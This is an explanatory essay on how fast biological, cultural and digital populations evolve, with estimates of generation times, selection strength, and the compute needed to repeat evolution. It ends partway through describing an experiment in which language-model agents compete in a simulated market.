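Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023), in *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years*, estimate that a human generation lasted 26.9 years on average, which makes about 9,300 generations in that period. Fathers were 30.7 years old on average when they conceived a child, and mothers 23.2. The method works because older parents pass on a different mix of new mutations than younger ones do. The researchers measured this difference in 1,247 Icelandic families, then used it to infer parents' ages from 25.3 million variants that arose at different times.

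The average generation length rose and fell over time, dropping from 29.8 years about 38,000 years ago to 24.9 years about 6,400 years ago. These swings are less certain, because other things can also change the mix of mutations. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Limited role of generation time changes in driving the evolution*, found that no plausible change in parents' ages could explain all the mutation patterns at once. Generation length also differed between populations. For the ancestors of today's Europeans and Asians, Wang's team estimates only 20 to 21 years, which would make about 12,000 generations in 250,000 years instead of 9,300.

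### Selection in the last 10,000 years

Most mammals lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, after they are weaned. Many people keep it for life, in Europe mainly because of one genetic variant. *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009) notes that this variant was very rare or absent among central Europe's first farmers. According to *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, it began to spread about 6,000 years ago, with a selection coefficient (*s*, the proportional advantage in reproduction per generation) of 0.0194. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* reports that by AD 1200, 72% of people in Germany could digest lactose as adults, about the same as today. It estimates that the main period of selection lasted roughly 4,000 years, or 150 generations.

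Estimates based only on the DNA of living people were much less consistent. One early estimate of *s* for the same variant was 0.09 to 0.19. *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation* later estimated it at 0.025, with a range from 0.003 to 0.19. A variant would spread about sixty times as fast at the top of that range as at the bottom.

Tibetans carry a variant of the gene *EPAS1* that helps them live at high altitude. *Evolutionary history of Tibetans inferred from whole-genome sequencing* traces it to a population related to the Denisovans, an extinct group of humans. *Human genetic history on the Tibetan Plateau in the past 5100 years* reports that a person on the plateau about 5,100 years ago had two copies of the variant. Of 17 people from the same site 4,800 to 3,900 years ago, 11 had one copy each. Everyone has two copies of the gene, so the variant made up 11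 of 34 copies, or 32%. The figure among Tibetans today is 75%, according to *Ancient genomes from the Himalayas illuminate the genetic history of Tibetans*.

A rise from 32% to 75% in about 160 generations requires an advantage of roughly 1.1% per copy. The figure is rough because migration may have caused part of the rise and today's Tibetans may not descend mainly from the people at that site. Tibetans' ancestors also got the variant from another population, so they didn't have to wait for the mutation to arise.

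The largest study of this kind, Akbari, Perry and colleagues' *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026), covers 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. For each variant, the researchers tested whether the date when people lived helped predict its frequency, after allowing for ancestry. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had acted steadily in one direction, with a median *s* of 0.86%. The study must have missed many weaker cases, so the typical advantage of a favoured variant is probably smaller.

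Akbari and colleagues estimate that steady selection caused only about 2% of the changes in the frequency of gene variants. Chance and fluctuating selection had much larger effects. Selection also changed direction. One variant of the gene *TYK2* rose from almost nothing to 9% between about 9,000 and 3,000 years ago. It then fell to 3%, perhaps because tuberculosis had become common. People with two copies of the variant are very likely to fall ill with the disease.

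### How long a variant takes to spread

Suppose a variant makes up a share *p* of all copies of a gene, and each copy raises its bearer's reproduction by a proportion *s*. The odds *p*/(1 − *p*) then grow by a factor of 1 + *s* each generation. A population of *N* individuals with two copies each has 2*N* copies. Strictly, *N* is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of random drift.

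A new variant starts as one copy, so its odds are about 1 to 2*N*. When all copies but one carry it, the odds are about 2*N* to 1. The odds therefore have to grow by a factor of (2*N*)², and the number of generations *T* that this takes is given by

(1 + s)ᵀ = (2N)²

For small values of *s*, this simplifies to

T ≈ (2/s) ln(2N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With *s* = 0.05 and *N* = 10,000, it gives 40 × 9.9, or 396 generations. The table converts that number to calendar time, using several of the AI generation lengths estimated earlier.

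| Generation | Length | Time for 396 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 26.9 years | 10,700 years |
| AI model trained from scratch | 130 days | 141 years |
| One per quarter | 3 months | 99 years |
| AI model given further training | 20 days | 22 years |
| One per day | 1 day | 13 months |
| One per hour | 1 hour | 17 days |
| Agent instructions tested for 40 minutes | 43 minutes | 12 days |

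The time selection takes depends far more on the strength of selection than on the size of the population. Doubling *s* roughly halves the time, while a population of ten million takes only 1.7 times as long as one of 10,000. The time also depends on how common the variant is at the start. With *s* = 0.05, a variant is very rare or nearly universal for most of the 396 generations, and it takes only 88 generations to go from 10% to 90%.

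The values of *s* in Akbari's study are for people with two copies of a variant, so they have to be halved before they go into the formula. This makes the median advantage 0.43% per copy. At that rate, a new variant would take about 4,600 generations, or 124,000 years, to spread through a population of 10,000. In the last 10,000 years, a variant could have risen from a frequency of 10% to about 35%. This fits the study's findings, since at most a third of its cases look like new mutations that selection has favoured ever since they arose. Most of the others involve variants much older than the selection acting on them.

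The formula also assumes that the variant survives its first few generations, when there are so few copies that all of them can disappear by chance. A new variant with a small advantage survives this period with a probability of about 2*s*, so about nine in ten new variants with *s* = 0.05 are lost.

Estimates of how long gradual selection takes don't apply when someone replaces the whole population at once, as when a company moves all its customers to a new model. If only the carriers of a variant can reproduce, the variant takes over in a single generation.

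In organisms that reproduce without sex, such as bacteria, each individual usually has one copy of each gene, so 2*N* in the formula becomes *N*, and the example takes 368 generations instead of 396.

Sex makes a larger difference when several useful variants arise at about the same time. In a sexual population, two variants that arise in different individuals can end up together in one descendant, so both can spread at once. Without sex, the two lineages compete, which biologists call clonal interference, and one variant is usually lost unless it arises again in the winning lineage. Ten useful variants that had to spread one after another would need about 3,700 generations. AI models that developers copy whole have the same problem, but a file of instructions can combine paragraphs from several earlier files.

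### What breeders can do

Breeders usually care about traits that depend on many genes, such as size or temperament. They predict how far a trait will move in one generation with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

The selection differential *S* is the difference between the average of the animals chosen as parents and the population average. The response *R* is how far the offspring's average moves. The heritability *h*² is the share of the differences between individuals that parents pass on genetically. If the chosen parents are 10 centimetres taller than average and the heritability is 0.4, their offspring will be 4 centimetres taller than average.

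The best-known test of strong selection on behaviour began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to breed tame foxes near Novosibirsk. He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. In each generation, he and his colleague Lyudmila Trut let only about 5% of the males and 20% of the females breed, choosing them by how they reacted to people.

If tameness follows a bell curve, the top 5% average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the top 20% average 1.40, so the parents together averaged 1.73. Trut estimated that about 35% of the differences in the foxes' reactions to people were genetic. The equation predicts that tameness rises by 0.35 × 1.73, or about 0.6 standard deviations, per generation.

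By the tenth generation, 18% of the fox pups belonged to the researchers' "elite" class, which whimpered for attention and licked people's hands like dogs. By the twentieth generation, 35% did. In 1999, after 40 years and 30 to 35 generations, Trut reported that the share had reached 70 to 80%. However, the founders' ancestors came from Canadian fur farms, where people had bred foxes since the late 19th century, so some of the change may have begun before the experiment did.

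Human traits have changed far more slowly than those of Belyaev's foxes. Akbari and colleagues found that selection lowered a genetic score for body fat by about one standard deviation over the past 10,000 years. That is about 0.003 standard deviations per generation, compared with 0.6 predicted for the foxes. If an AI population produced a new generation every three months, twenty generations of selection as strong as Belyaev's would take five years.

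Breeders can also select too strongly. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik note in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022) that beyond some point, stronger selection brings faster progress at first but less in the long run, because it removes genetic variation that later generations could have used.

### Waiting for the right mutation

Selection can't spread a variant that doesn't exist yet. In humans, any particular one-letter change in the DNA arises in roughly one of every 100 million copies per generation. A population of 10,000 has 20,000 copies, and a new variant with *s* = 0.05 has about a 10% chance of surviving. The average wait for one that survives is

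1 / (20,000 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.1) = 50,000 generations

or about 1.3 million years. Once the variant has established itself, it needs only about 400 generations to spread. In a population of ten million, the wait would fall to 50 generations. A larger population therefore greatly shortens the search for a variant, although it slightly lengthens the spread.

In February 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from almost identical cells. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold before the food runs out. Growing a hundredfold takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100), so the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations a day. They reached 75,000 generations in 2022 and should have passed 80,000 since then. In humans, 80,000 generations would take more than two million years.

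The bacteria improved quickly at first and then more slowly, but they never stopped improving. After 10,000 generations, they grew roughly 50% faster than their ancestor when the two competed in the same flask. After 50,000 generations, they grew about 70% faster.

The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. In one of the twelve populations, cells that could use it appeared after about 31,500 generations, or some 15 years. Within another 2,000 generations they made up most of that population. The ability therefore took more than fifteen times as long to appear as to spread.

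To find out why citrate use took so long to evolve, Lenski's group thawed frozen samples from earlier stages of the experiment and let them evolve again. Only samples from about generation 20,000 onwards produced citrate users at a noticeable rate. One or more earlier mutations had apparently made the final step possible.

The conditions also mattered. In 2016 a group led by Dustin Van Hofwegen grew *E. coli* with citrate as almost the only food and got citrate users in as few as 12 generations. At one generation per day, 31,500 generations would take 86 years and 12 would take less than two weeks. A lineage that reproduces quickly may therefore still go a long time without gaining a new ability, unless someone creates conditions that reward that ability directly.

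### How much can selection teach a population?

Biologists have also tried to measure the speed of evolution by the information that selection adds to a population. The geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed a measure in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), which defines genetic information by how unlikely it is to arise by chance. If a variant starts with a share *p* of the population and takes over completely, selection has added log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a variant that starts at one in sixteen adds four bits. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) criticises this method partly because it can credit the spread of a single variant with more than one bit.

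Kimura concluded that selection can add at most about one bit per generation. If every pair has four offspring and only two survive, selection can at best double the share of a favoured type, and each doubling is one bit. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a more general limit that he first derived in 1995. If each pair has *b* offspring, the long-term gain is at most

log₂(b/2) bits per generation

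which is one bit for four offspring and two bits for eight. Actual gains would usually be much smaller. Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises reproduction by 20%. It would almost never arise all at once, so he splits it into ten stages of four bits, each with an advantage of 2%. At each stage, one individual in sixteen already has the right variant, and it takes about 130 generations for half the population to have it. The ten stages take 1,300 generations, at an average of 0.03 bits per generation. In humans, that would take 35,000 years.

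In 1999, the physicist David MacKay calculated that a population that reproduces sexually can gain information much faster than Kimura and Worden had found. In his model, a genome has *G* positions, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. In each generation, the better half of the population breeds. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains about one bit per generation, which matches Kimura's and Worden's results. With sex, it gains of the order of √*G* bits per generation.

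The square root comes from the spread between individuals. If each position is good or bad at random, the number of good ones has a standard deviation of √*G*/2. For a genome of 100 million positions, that is 5,000. On a bell curve, the better half of the population averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so its offspring have about 4,000 more good positions than the previous generation. Sex then reshuffles the genes and restores most of the spread, so the next round of selection can add nearly as many.

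Worden calls MacKay's model absurd because real genes depend on each other. A chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails, so he argues that the effects of genes should be multiplied instead of added. But that change alone does not change MacKay's result. If every good position multiplies fitness by the same factor, the individuals with the most good positions are still the fittest, and the same half of the population breeds. Worden's case is stronger when a variant is useless without several others, as in his example of the sense organ.

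Hledík, Barton and Tkačik prove a limit that explains much of the disagreement. They measure information by how far selection shifts the likely outcome from what chance alone would have produced. In each generation, the gain is at most

k × N × C

where *N* is the population size and *C* measures how much fitness varies between individuals. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. If the better half breeds and the rest don't, *C* is one bit, so the limit for a sexual population of 10,000 is 20,000 bits per generation. Real gains may be far lower, but MacKay's 4,000 would be allowed.

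According to Hledík and colleagues, Kimura and Worden got much stricter limits because their models left out chance. Selection strong enough to guarantee an outcome gains only one bit per unit of *C*, while weak selection can gain up to *N* bits per unit by slightly improving the odds at many places in the genome. In one simulation, a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes maintained 88 bits this way, with less than a tenth of a bit in each gene. Human evolution seems to have worked similarly for at least some traits. In Akbari's study, the signal of selection on the genetic score for schizophrenia disappeared only after the researchers excluded 825 places in the genome.

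Worden uses his limit to argue that human brains contain very little new design compared with those of other primates, because there wasn't enough time to add much. He counts 10,000 generations in the last two million years, but at 26.9 years per generation there were about 74,000. If the brain gained a tenth of a bit per generation, as he supposes for animals in general, it would have gained about 7,400 bits in that time, compared with the 10 million he allows for the whole history of animal brains.

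For AI models, these limits apply only to the information that selection adds. A developer who picks the best of 16 candidate models gains at most four bits from the choice. Training isn't bound by these limits because it doesn't work by choosing between models.

### How fast culture changes

People also inherit tools, customs and knowledge, which can change even when their genes don't. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared 573 measurements of how fast human technology changed with 503 of how fast animals' bodies did. For technology, he used simple dimensions, such as length and thickness, of things like arrowheads, pots and houses.

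| Interval | Typical change in technology | Typical change in animals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 years | 42% | 6% |

Technology and animals both change less per year when the change is measured over longer periods. In Perreault's results, a thousand times as many years brought only about 16 times as much change in technology and about four times as much in animals. Trends slow down or reverse over long periods, so short-term changes partly cancel out. Predicting a year of change in AI systems by multiplying one month's change by twelve would have the same problem.

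Perreault warns that his comparison may understate how fast culture changes. When pots in one place change suddenly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the local people changed their style or newcomers replaced them. He therefore used only cases that looked continuous, which probably left out some of the fastest changes.

Modern culture may evolve more slowly than it seems to. The biologist Armand Leroi and his colleagues found that pop songs, novels, medical articles and cars changed about as fast as a dozen kinds of animals, including Darwin's finches and peppered moths (Inside Science, *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?*, 2020). But according to Scientific American, biologists had originally studied those animals in the hope of seeing evolution happen within decades. The animals were therefore probably among the fastest to evolve.

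Perreault objected that the animals have a new generation about every year. He thought culture should be compared with an animal that lives as long as humans do, and that culture would then change much faster. Leroi agreed that culture changes faster than human biology, but replied that songs have short generations too, since it takes about a year to write, record and release a song inspired by an earlier one. He also expected that computers, which the study didn't include, would turn out to evolve very fast.

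It isn't always clear what a generation of culture is. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* discusses the philosopher Kim Sterelny's objection that people usually learn a skill from several others and partly by trying it themselves. A skill then has no single parent, so selection can't act on it the way it acts on genes passed from parent to child. Agents that learn from many earlier agents' notes would raise the same difficulty.

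Cultural change can also start genetic change. Itan and colleagues argue that being able to digest milk as an adult would have been of little use without a supply of fresh milk. People had to keep dairy animals before selection could favour the genetic variant for digesting milk, which then took thousands of years to become common.

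## How much computing would it take to repeat human evolution?

Simulating every animal brain from the first neurons to modern humans would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP. All the world's AI chips in late 2026, running at full speed, would need about 30 billion years to do this. Repeating only the last 10,000 years of human life would take about a millionth as much computing, and AI systems that start from a trained model don't have to repeat even that.

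### The evolution anchor

The figure of 10⁴¹ comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on when AI might transform the economy. Cotra compared the computing needed to train such an AI with several quantities from biology, which she called anchors. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied three rough estimates:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second each × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

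The number of animals is based on nematodes, tiny worms of which between 10²⁰ and 10²² are alive at any time. One well-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, so 10⁴ FLOP per second allows roughly one operation per connection per second. Animals split from other forms of life about 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which Cotra rounds down to 10¹⁶.

The calculation treats the average human ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, seven billion human brains do 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, almost as much as all nematodes combined. But for nearly all of evolutionary history there were few humans or none, while the number of tiny animals probably stayed about the same, so human brains add little to the total.

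In an earlier paper, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom asked how fast a computer would have to be to repeat a billion years of evolution in one year. They counted neurons instead of animals. If each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. They multiplied this by ten to cover other animals, then varied how detailed the simulation of each neuron was. The totals below follow from their inputs.

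| How the simulation treats neurons | FLOP per second per neuron | Total for a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as single units | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Realistic electrical activity | 1.2 million | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many separate parts within each neuron | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that it would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, sustained for a year. The top of that range matches the table, but their inputs give 10³⁴ at the bottom, a thousand times more than they state. Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP in total is slightly below the table's lowest figure.

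### The gap in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would bring the total to about 50 million by the end of 2026. Each H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at low precision:

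50 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP per year

This is an upper limit, since some chips are not yet installed and, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes, real performance can differ from the specifications. Even at that limit, the world's AI chips do only about a hundredth as many operations per second as the worms in Cotra's estimate. They would have to run for 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, to reach 10⁴¹ FLOP.

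A single training run takes far less computing than repeating evolution would. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training computing for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so 10²⁷ FLOP is a cautious estimate for the largest run in late 2026. By Cotra's count, that equals 100 seconds of evolution.

If the world's capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the total would reach 10⁴¹ after about 25 years, but capacity would have to grow 30-billion-fold by then. AI companies' spending on chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, so that spending can't grow more than about a hundredfold unless the economy grows too. The rest would have to come from cheaper computing. Epoch AI finds that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and if capacity grew only that fast, reaching 10⁴¹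 would take 87 years.

### Repeating only human history

For changes that took humans millennia, most of this calculation is irrelevant, because brains had already evolved. The cost of repeating a stretch of human history depends on how many people lived through it:

person-years × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

All the people who ever lived add up to roughly two trillion years of life, most of it probably in the last 10,000 years. Repeating those years would take about 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP. If the population averaged one million before farming, going back 250,000 years instead of 10,000 adds only 0.24 trillion person-years. Shulman and Bostrom put the population before farming at under ten million, and even at that limit the computing required would only roughly double.

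A simulation wouldn't have to include everyone, though. It could follow just 10,000 people at a time as a genetic variant with a 5% advantage spreads through the population, which takes about 400 generations, or nearly 11,000 years.

| What the simulation repeats | FLOP | Time at late-2026 capacity | Time if capacity grows 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All animals with neurons | 10⁴¹ | 32 billion years | 25 years |
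| Everyone in the last 250,000 years | 7 × 10³⁴ | 22,000 years | 10 years |
| Everyone in the last 10,000 years | 6 × 10³⁴ | 20,000 years | 10 years |
| 10,000 people for 250,000 years | 8 × 10³¹ | 25 years | 3.4 years |
| 10,000 people for 10,000 years | 3 × 10³⁰ | 1 year | 8 months |

These times assume that one project gets all the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, probably the largest user, had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about a tenth of those running at the time.

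Generations also have to happen in order. To fit 10,000 years into one year, the simulated people would have to live 10,000 times as fast as real people. At 12 times human speed, which is the speed of a leading language model, they would need more than 800 years, however many chips were available. A simulation could avoid this delay only by testing each person in much less than a lifetime.

The largest uncertainty is how much computing a brain does. A human brain has just under 10¹¹ neurons, so Shulman and Bostrom's neuron models give a range of 10¹¹ to 10²¹ FLOP per second. The computing needed for the table's last row could therefore be anywhere from less than one leading training run to a million years of the world's computing. By comparison, simulating everyone instead of 10,000 people raises the total about 20,000-fold, and extending the period from 10,000 to 250,000 years raises it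 at most 25-fold.

### The cost of a world to live in

All these totals leave out the computing needed to simulate an environment. Shulman and Bostrom point out that simulating one in full physical detail would be infeasible. Robots could evolve in the real world instead, but only at real-world speed, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

Simulating even a crude environment increases the computing needed by a far larger proportion for worms than for people. A games console does about 10¹³ operations per second. Giving every simulated person that much computing for their surroundings would add 1% to the computing needed for their brain, which Cotra puts at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Giving the same amount to every nematode would multiply the total by a billion.

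Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would look much like nature. A designer could use abstract problems that become gradually harder, which would take less computing and test reasoning more directly. This is plausible for general problem-solving but less convincing for traits such as cooperation or deception, because whether they are an advantage depends on what others in the population do.

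### How much could a directed search save?

Natural selection doesn't favour intelligence as such. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from what it learns. Unrelated contests, such as those between parasites and immune systems, also drive much of selection. Mutations that have always been lethal keep arising, though an engineer could exclude them.

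Cotra adds that population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, so they were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, since a clever animal can still die in a flood. As evidence that engineers can do better, she cites AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Training it took about 10²³ FLOP, which she estimates is less than evolution used in one second. If engineers needed as much computing as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than a primitive jellyfish.

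Nobody knows how large the total saving would be. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of 10 orders of magnitude would cut Cotra's total to 10³¹ FLOP, or about three years of the world's computing. A saving of 25 would cut it to 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one H100 can do in five seconds. This range is too wide to show whether a directed search is feasible.

Cotra kept her estimate at 10⁴¹ despite these possible reductions, partly because she may have left out other computing the simulation would need. In animals with very few neurons, for example, simulating the DNA might take more computing than simulating the nervous system.

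### Was Earth lucky?

We know how long intelligence took to evolve on only one planet, and we could not have found ourselves on a planet where it didn't evolve. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence evolves on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Even then, anyone who asked how likely it was to evolve would live on a planet where it had. If the odds were that low on Earth, repeating its history once would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence, and the estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP would be far too low.

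How much this should worry us depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is evidence for theories on which many observers like us exist. This favours theories on which intelligence evolves easily, so strongly that hardly any biological evidence could outweigh it, which some philosophers find hard to accept. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all observers. We would then expect to find intelligence in our own past whether or not it evolves easily, so finding it doesn't help us tell which is true.

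Abilities that evolved outside the human line give better evidence, because we would exist with or without them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved memory and tool use separately, as have crows and elephants. This suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal didn't require extraordinary luck. It is weaker evidence about the steps before and after, because nervous systems may have evolved only once and no other living species has reached human-level intelligence.

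This problem is much smaller for the last 10,000 years. For example, people would still be here to ask about evolution if Europeans had never evolved the ability to digest milk as adults.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejects the whole approach. He recalls someone calculating in about 2006 that evolution had used roughly 10⁴³ operations and concluding that human-level AI was far off. Yudkowsky replies that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy in very different ways, and he argues that they use computation as differently.

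He also argues that anyone could have predicted that the estimate was too high. Repeating evolution is what someone would do if they had no idea how to design a mind. Researchers learn more over time and look for the method that uses the least computing, so the amount they need should fall.

This criticism only partly applies to Cotra, who used the number as a ceiling. She doubted that evolution was the best anchor, but thought there was about a 90% chance that this much computing or less would be enough with the methods of 2020. The comparison with 20 watts doesn't rule out using the number this way, because evolution, unlike supplying 20 watts, is a process that has produced intelligence once.

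Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's overall forecast, which centred on the 2050s, was too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that it now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when their efficiency roughly tripled each year. But it also finds that AI has improved fairly smoothly as computing has grown, without the change of method that Yudkowsky expected.

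### Starting from a trained model

Leading models can often do more than a day's worth of skilled software work, after training that used about as much computing as a couple of minutes of evolution by Cotra's count. However, they learned from text by people whose brains had already evolved and whose cultures had accumulated knowledge for thousands of years. Training also improved their weights directly instead of relying on chance to produce better variants.

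A population that starts from such a model inherits all of this. The cost of further selection then depends on the number of generations, the number of variants in each and the cost of testing one. Suppose 10,000 sets of instructions compete for 396 generations, and each test uses a million tokens at 300 billion FLOP per token, which is within the range estimated for GPT-5:

396 × 10,000 × 10⁶ × 3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

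That is about a thousandth of the computing used in a leading training run, or about 12 seconds of the world's computing. If every variant also needed another 10²² FLOP of training, the total would rise to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about five days of the world's computing.

The 10⁴¹ estimate is for a search that starts without a working brain, so it is no reason to think that existing AI systems can't evolve quickly. The much smaller totals apply only if a useful variant already exists or is easy to find.

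## What have fast digital populations evolved, and how long did it take?

Self-copying programs have evolved, over thousands of generations, abilities that their ancestor lacked. Populations of language-model agents have changed their behaviour much faster, sometimes within about one generation, but only by spreading behaviour that the underlying model could already produce. None of the agent experiments shows a new ability or a lasting goal that nobody designed.

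### Programs that evolved logic

Avida is a software world in which small computer programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for processor time. The physicist Christoph Adami began building it in the 1990s. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to test whether random mutation and selection could produce something complicated. Lenski, a biologist, also started the long *E. coli* experiment.

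Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, which could copy themselves but do nothing else. A program gained extra processor time for each of nine logic functions it performed. The simplest doubled the program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 bits and marks every position where they match. No single mutation could give the original program even the simplest function.

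Each run lasted 15,873 generations, measured by the ancestor's life cycle, and 23 of the 50 populations evolved EQU. In the most closely studied population, it appeared after about 4,400 generations. The same number of human generations would take nearly 120,000 years. The first program with EQU differed from its parent by one mutation, but 35 of its 60 instructions were essential to the new function, and most of those 35 had built up during earlier steps.

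Lenski and his colleagues then ran 50 more populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None evolved it, although on average they produced nearly twice as many different programs as the earlier populations. The large reward for EQU was not enough on its own, because selection did not favor the simpler functions that EQU builds on unless they were rewarded too.

Progress also sometimes included a harmful step. In the closely studied population, one mutation destroyed a simple function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. The next mutation in that line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared.

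Lenski and colleagues give no running time. Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019) write in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* that a generation in Avida takes seconds. At five seconds each, 15,873 generations would take 22 hours, while Lenski's bacteria take more than six years to go through that many.

The researchers chose to reward EQU, but nobody designed the routes to it. Early versions of Avida produced results that nobody wanted. In *Digital Evolution*, an article on the software's history, Adami recalls leaving the system on overnight and finding "weird things" in the morning because a programming bug had sent evolution in a strange direction.

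### What 45,000 years of play bought

In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, beat the world champions 2–0. According to OpenAI, it had gone through about 45,000 years of play in ten months. It learned by playing against copies of itself (self-play), and training strengthened whatever helped it win. A professional who plays eight hours a day for ten years gets 3.3 years of play, so OpenAI Five trained on more than 10,000 times as much.

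OpenAI accumulated those years by running many games at once. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain that they ran games at about half normal speed because this let them run more than twice as many simultaneously. At that speed, their average of 250 years of play per day would have required about 180,000 simultaneous games. Training took 180 days, so no unbroken sequence of games could contain more than about 90 days of play.

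Much of the experience was also redundant, because all the copies used nearly the same weights and played the same game. In one comparison, Berner and colleagues collected eight times as much play for each update to the weights. The system then needed 2.5 times fewer updates to reach a given skill level, so it used about three times as much play overall.

A year of human life also covers far more than a year of playing Dota. OpenAI Five could play 17 of the game's 117 characters, and it followed hand-written rules for buying items. The longest planning horizon the researchers tested was 6 to 12 minutes. When OpenAI tried up to 25 characters, the new ones reached only about the 95th percentile of players after several weeks of training.

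The same skill could be reached in less than 45,000 years. Once the researchers had a final design, they trained a new system from scratch in two months, using about a fifth as much computing as the original. The new system won more than 98% of its games against the original. Much of the original's experience came from training under game rules and designs that the researchers later changed.

Counting generations gives a much smaller number than counting years. OpenAI Five received new weights about once a minute, or roughly 260,000 times in 180 days, but Dalla Riva would call this the development of one model. The closest thing to reproduction was "surgery", the researchers' term for changing the model or its inputs while keeping what it had learned. They did this successfully just over twenty times and discarded many failed attempts.

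DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II system, in a league of agents that played one another. bit-tech quotes DeepMind as saying that the league ran for 14 days and that each agent experienced up to 200 years of play. Vinyals and Silver, two of the researchers, said in an online discussion that this maximum was equivalent to about 10 million ten-minute games.

Self-play can also waste experience by cycling through the same strategies. Inverse quotes the researchers' example of rock-paper-scissors, in which an agent that plays rock loses to one that learns paper, which loses to one that learns scissors, which loses to rock again. Each new agent beats the last, but the population doesn't improve. A common remedy is to keep old strategies as opponents. OpenAI Five played a fifth of its games against earlier versions of itself.

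Even after a longer training run of 44 days, AlphaStar was weak against unfamiliar tactics, according to The Register (2019). OpenAI Five was more robust, winning 99.4% of 7,257 public games, though its opponents abandoned 3,140 of those.

OpenAI Five showed one ability that its makers hadn't trained. It could play alongside human teammates, although copies of itself had always controlled the whole team in training. OpenAI was surprised at how well this worked. The ability was a side effect of learning to play with teammates, and it served the researchers' goal of winning.

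### Twenty agents in a market

A much smaller inheritance can change the behaviour of language-model agents. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents that all used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model's weights never changed, and the agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task.

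In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, there was no penalty for wrong answers, but agents paid one unit for each token they wrote.

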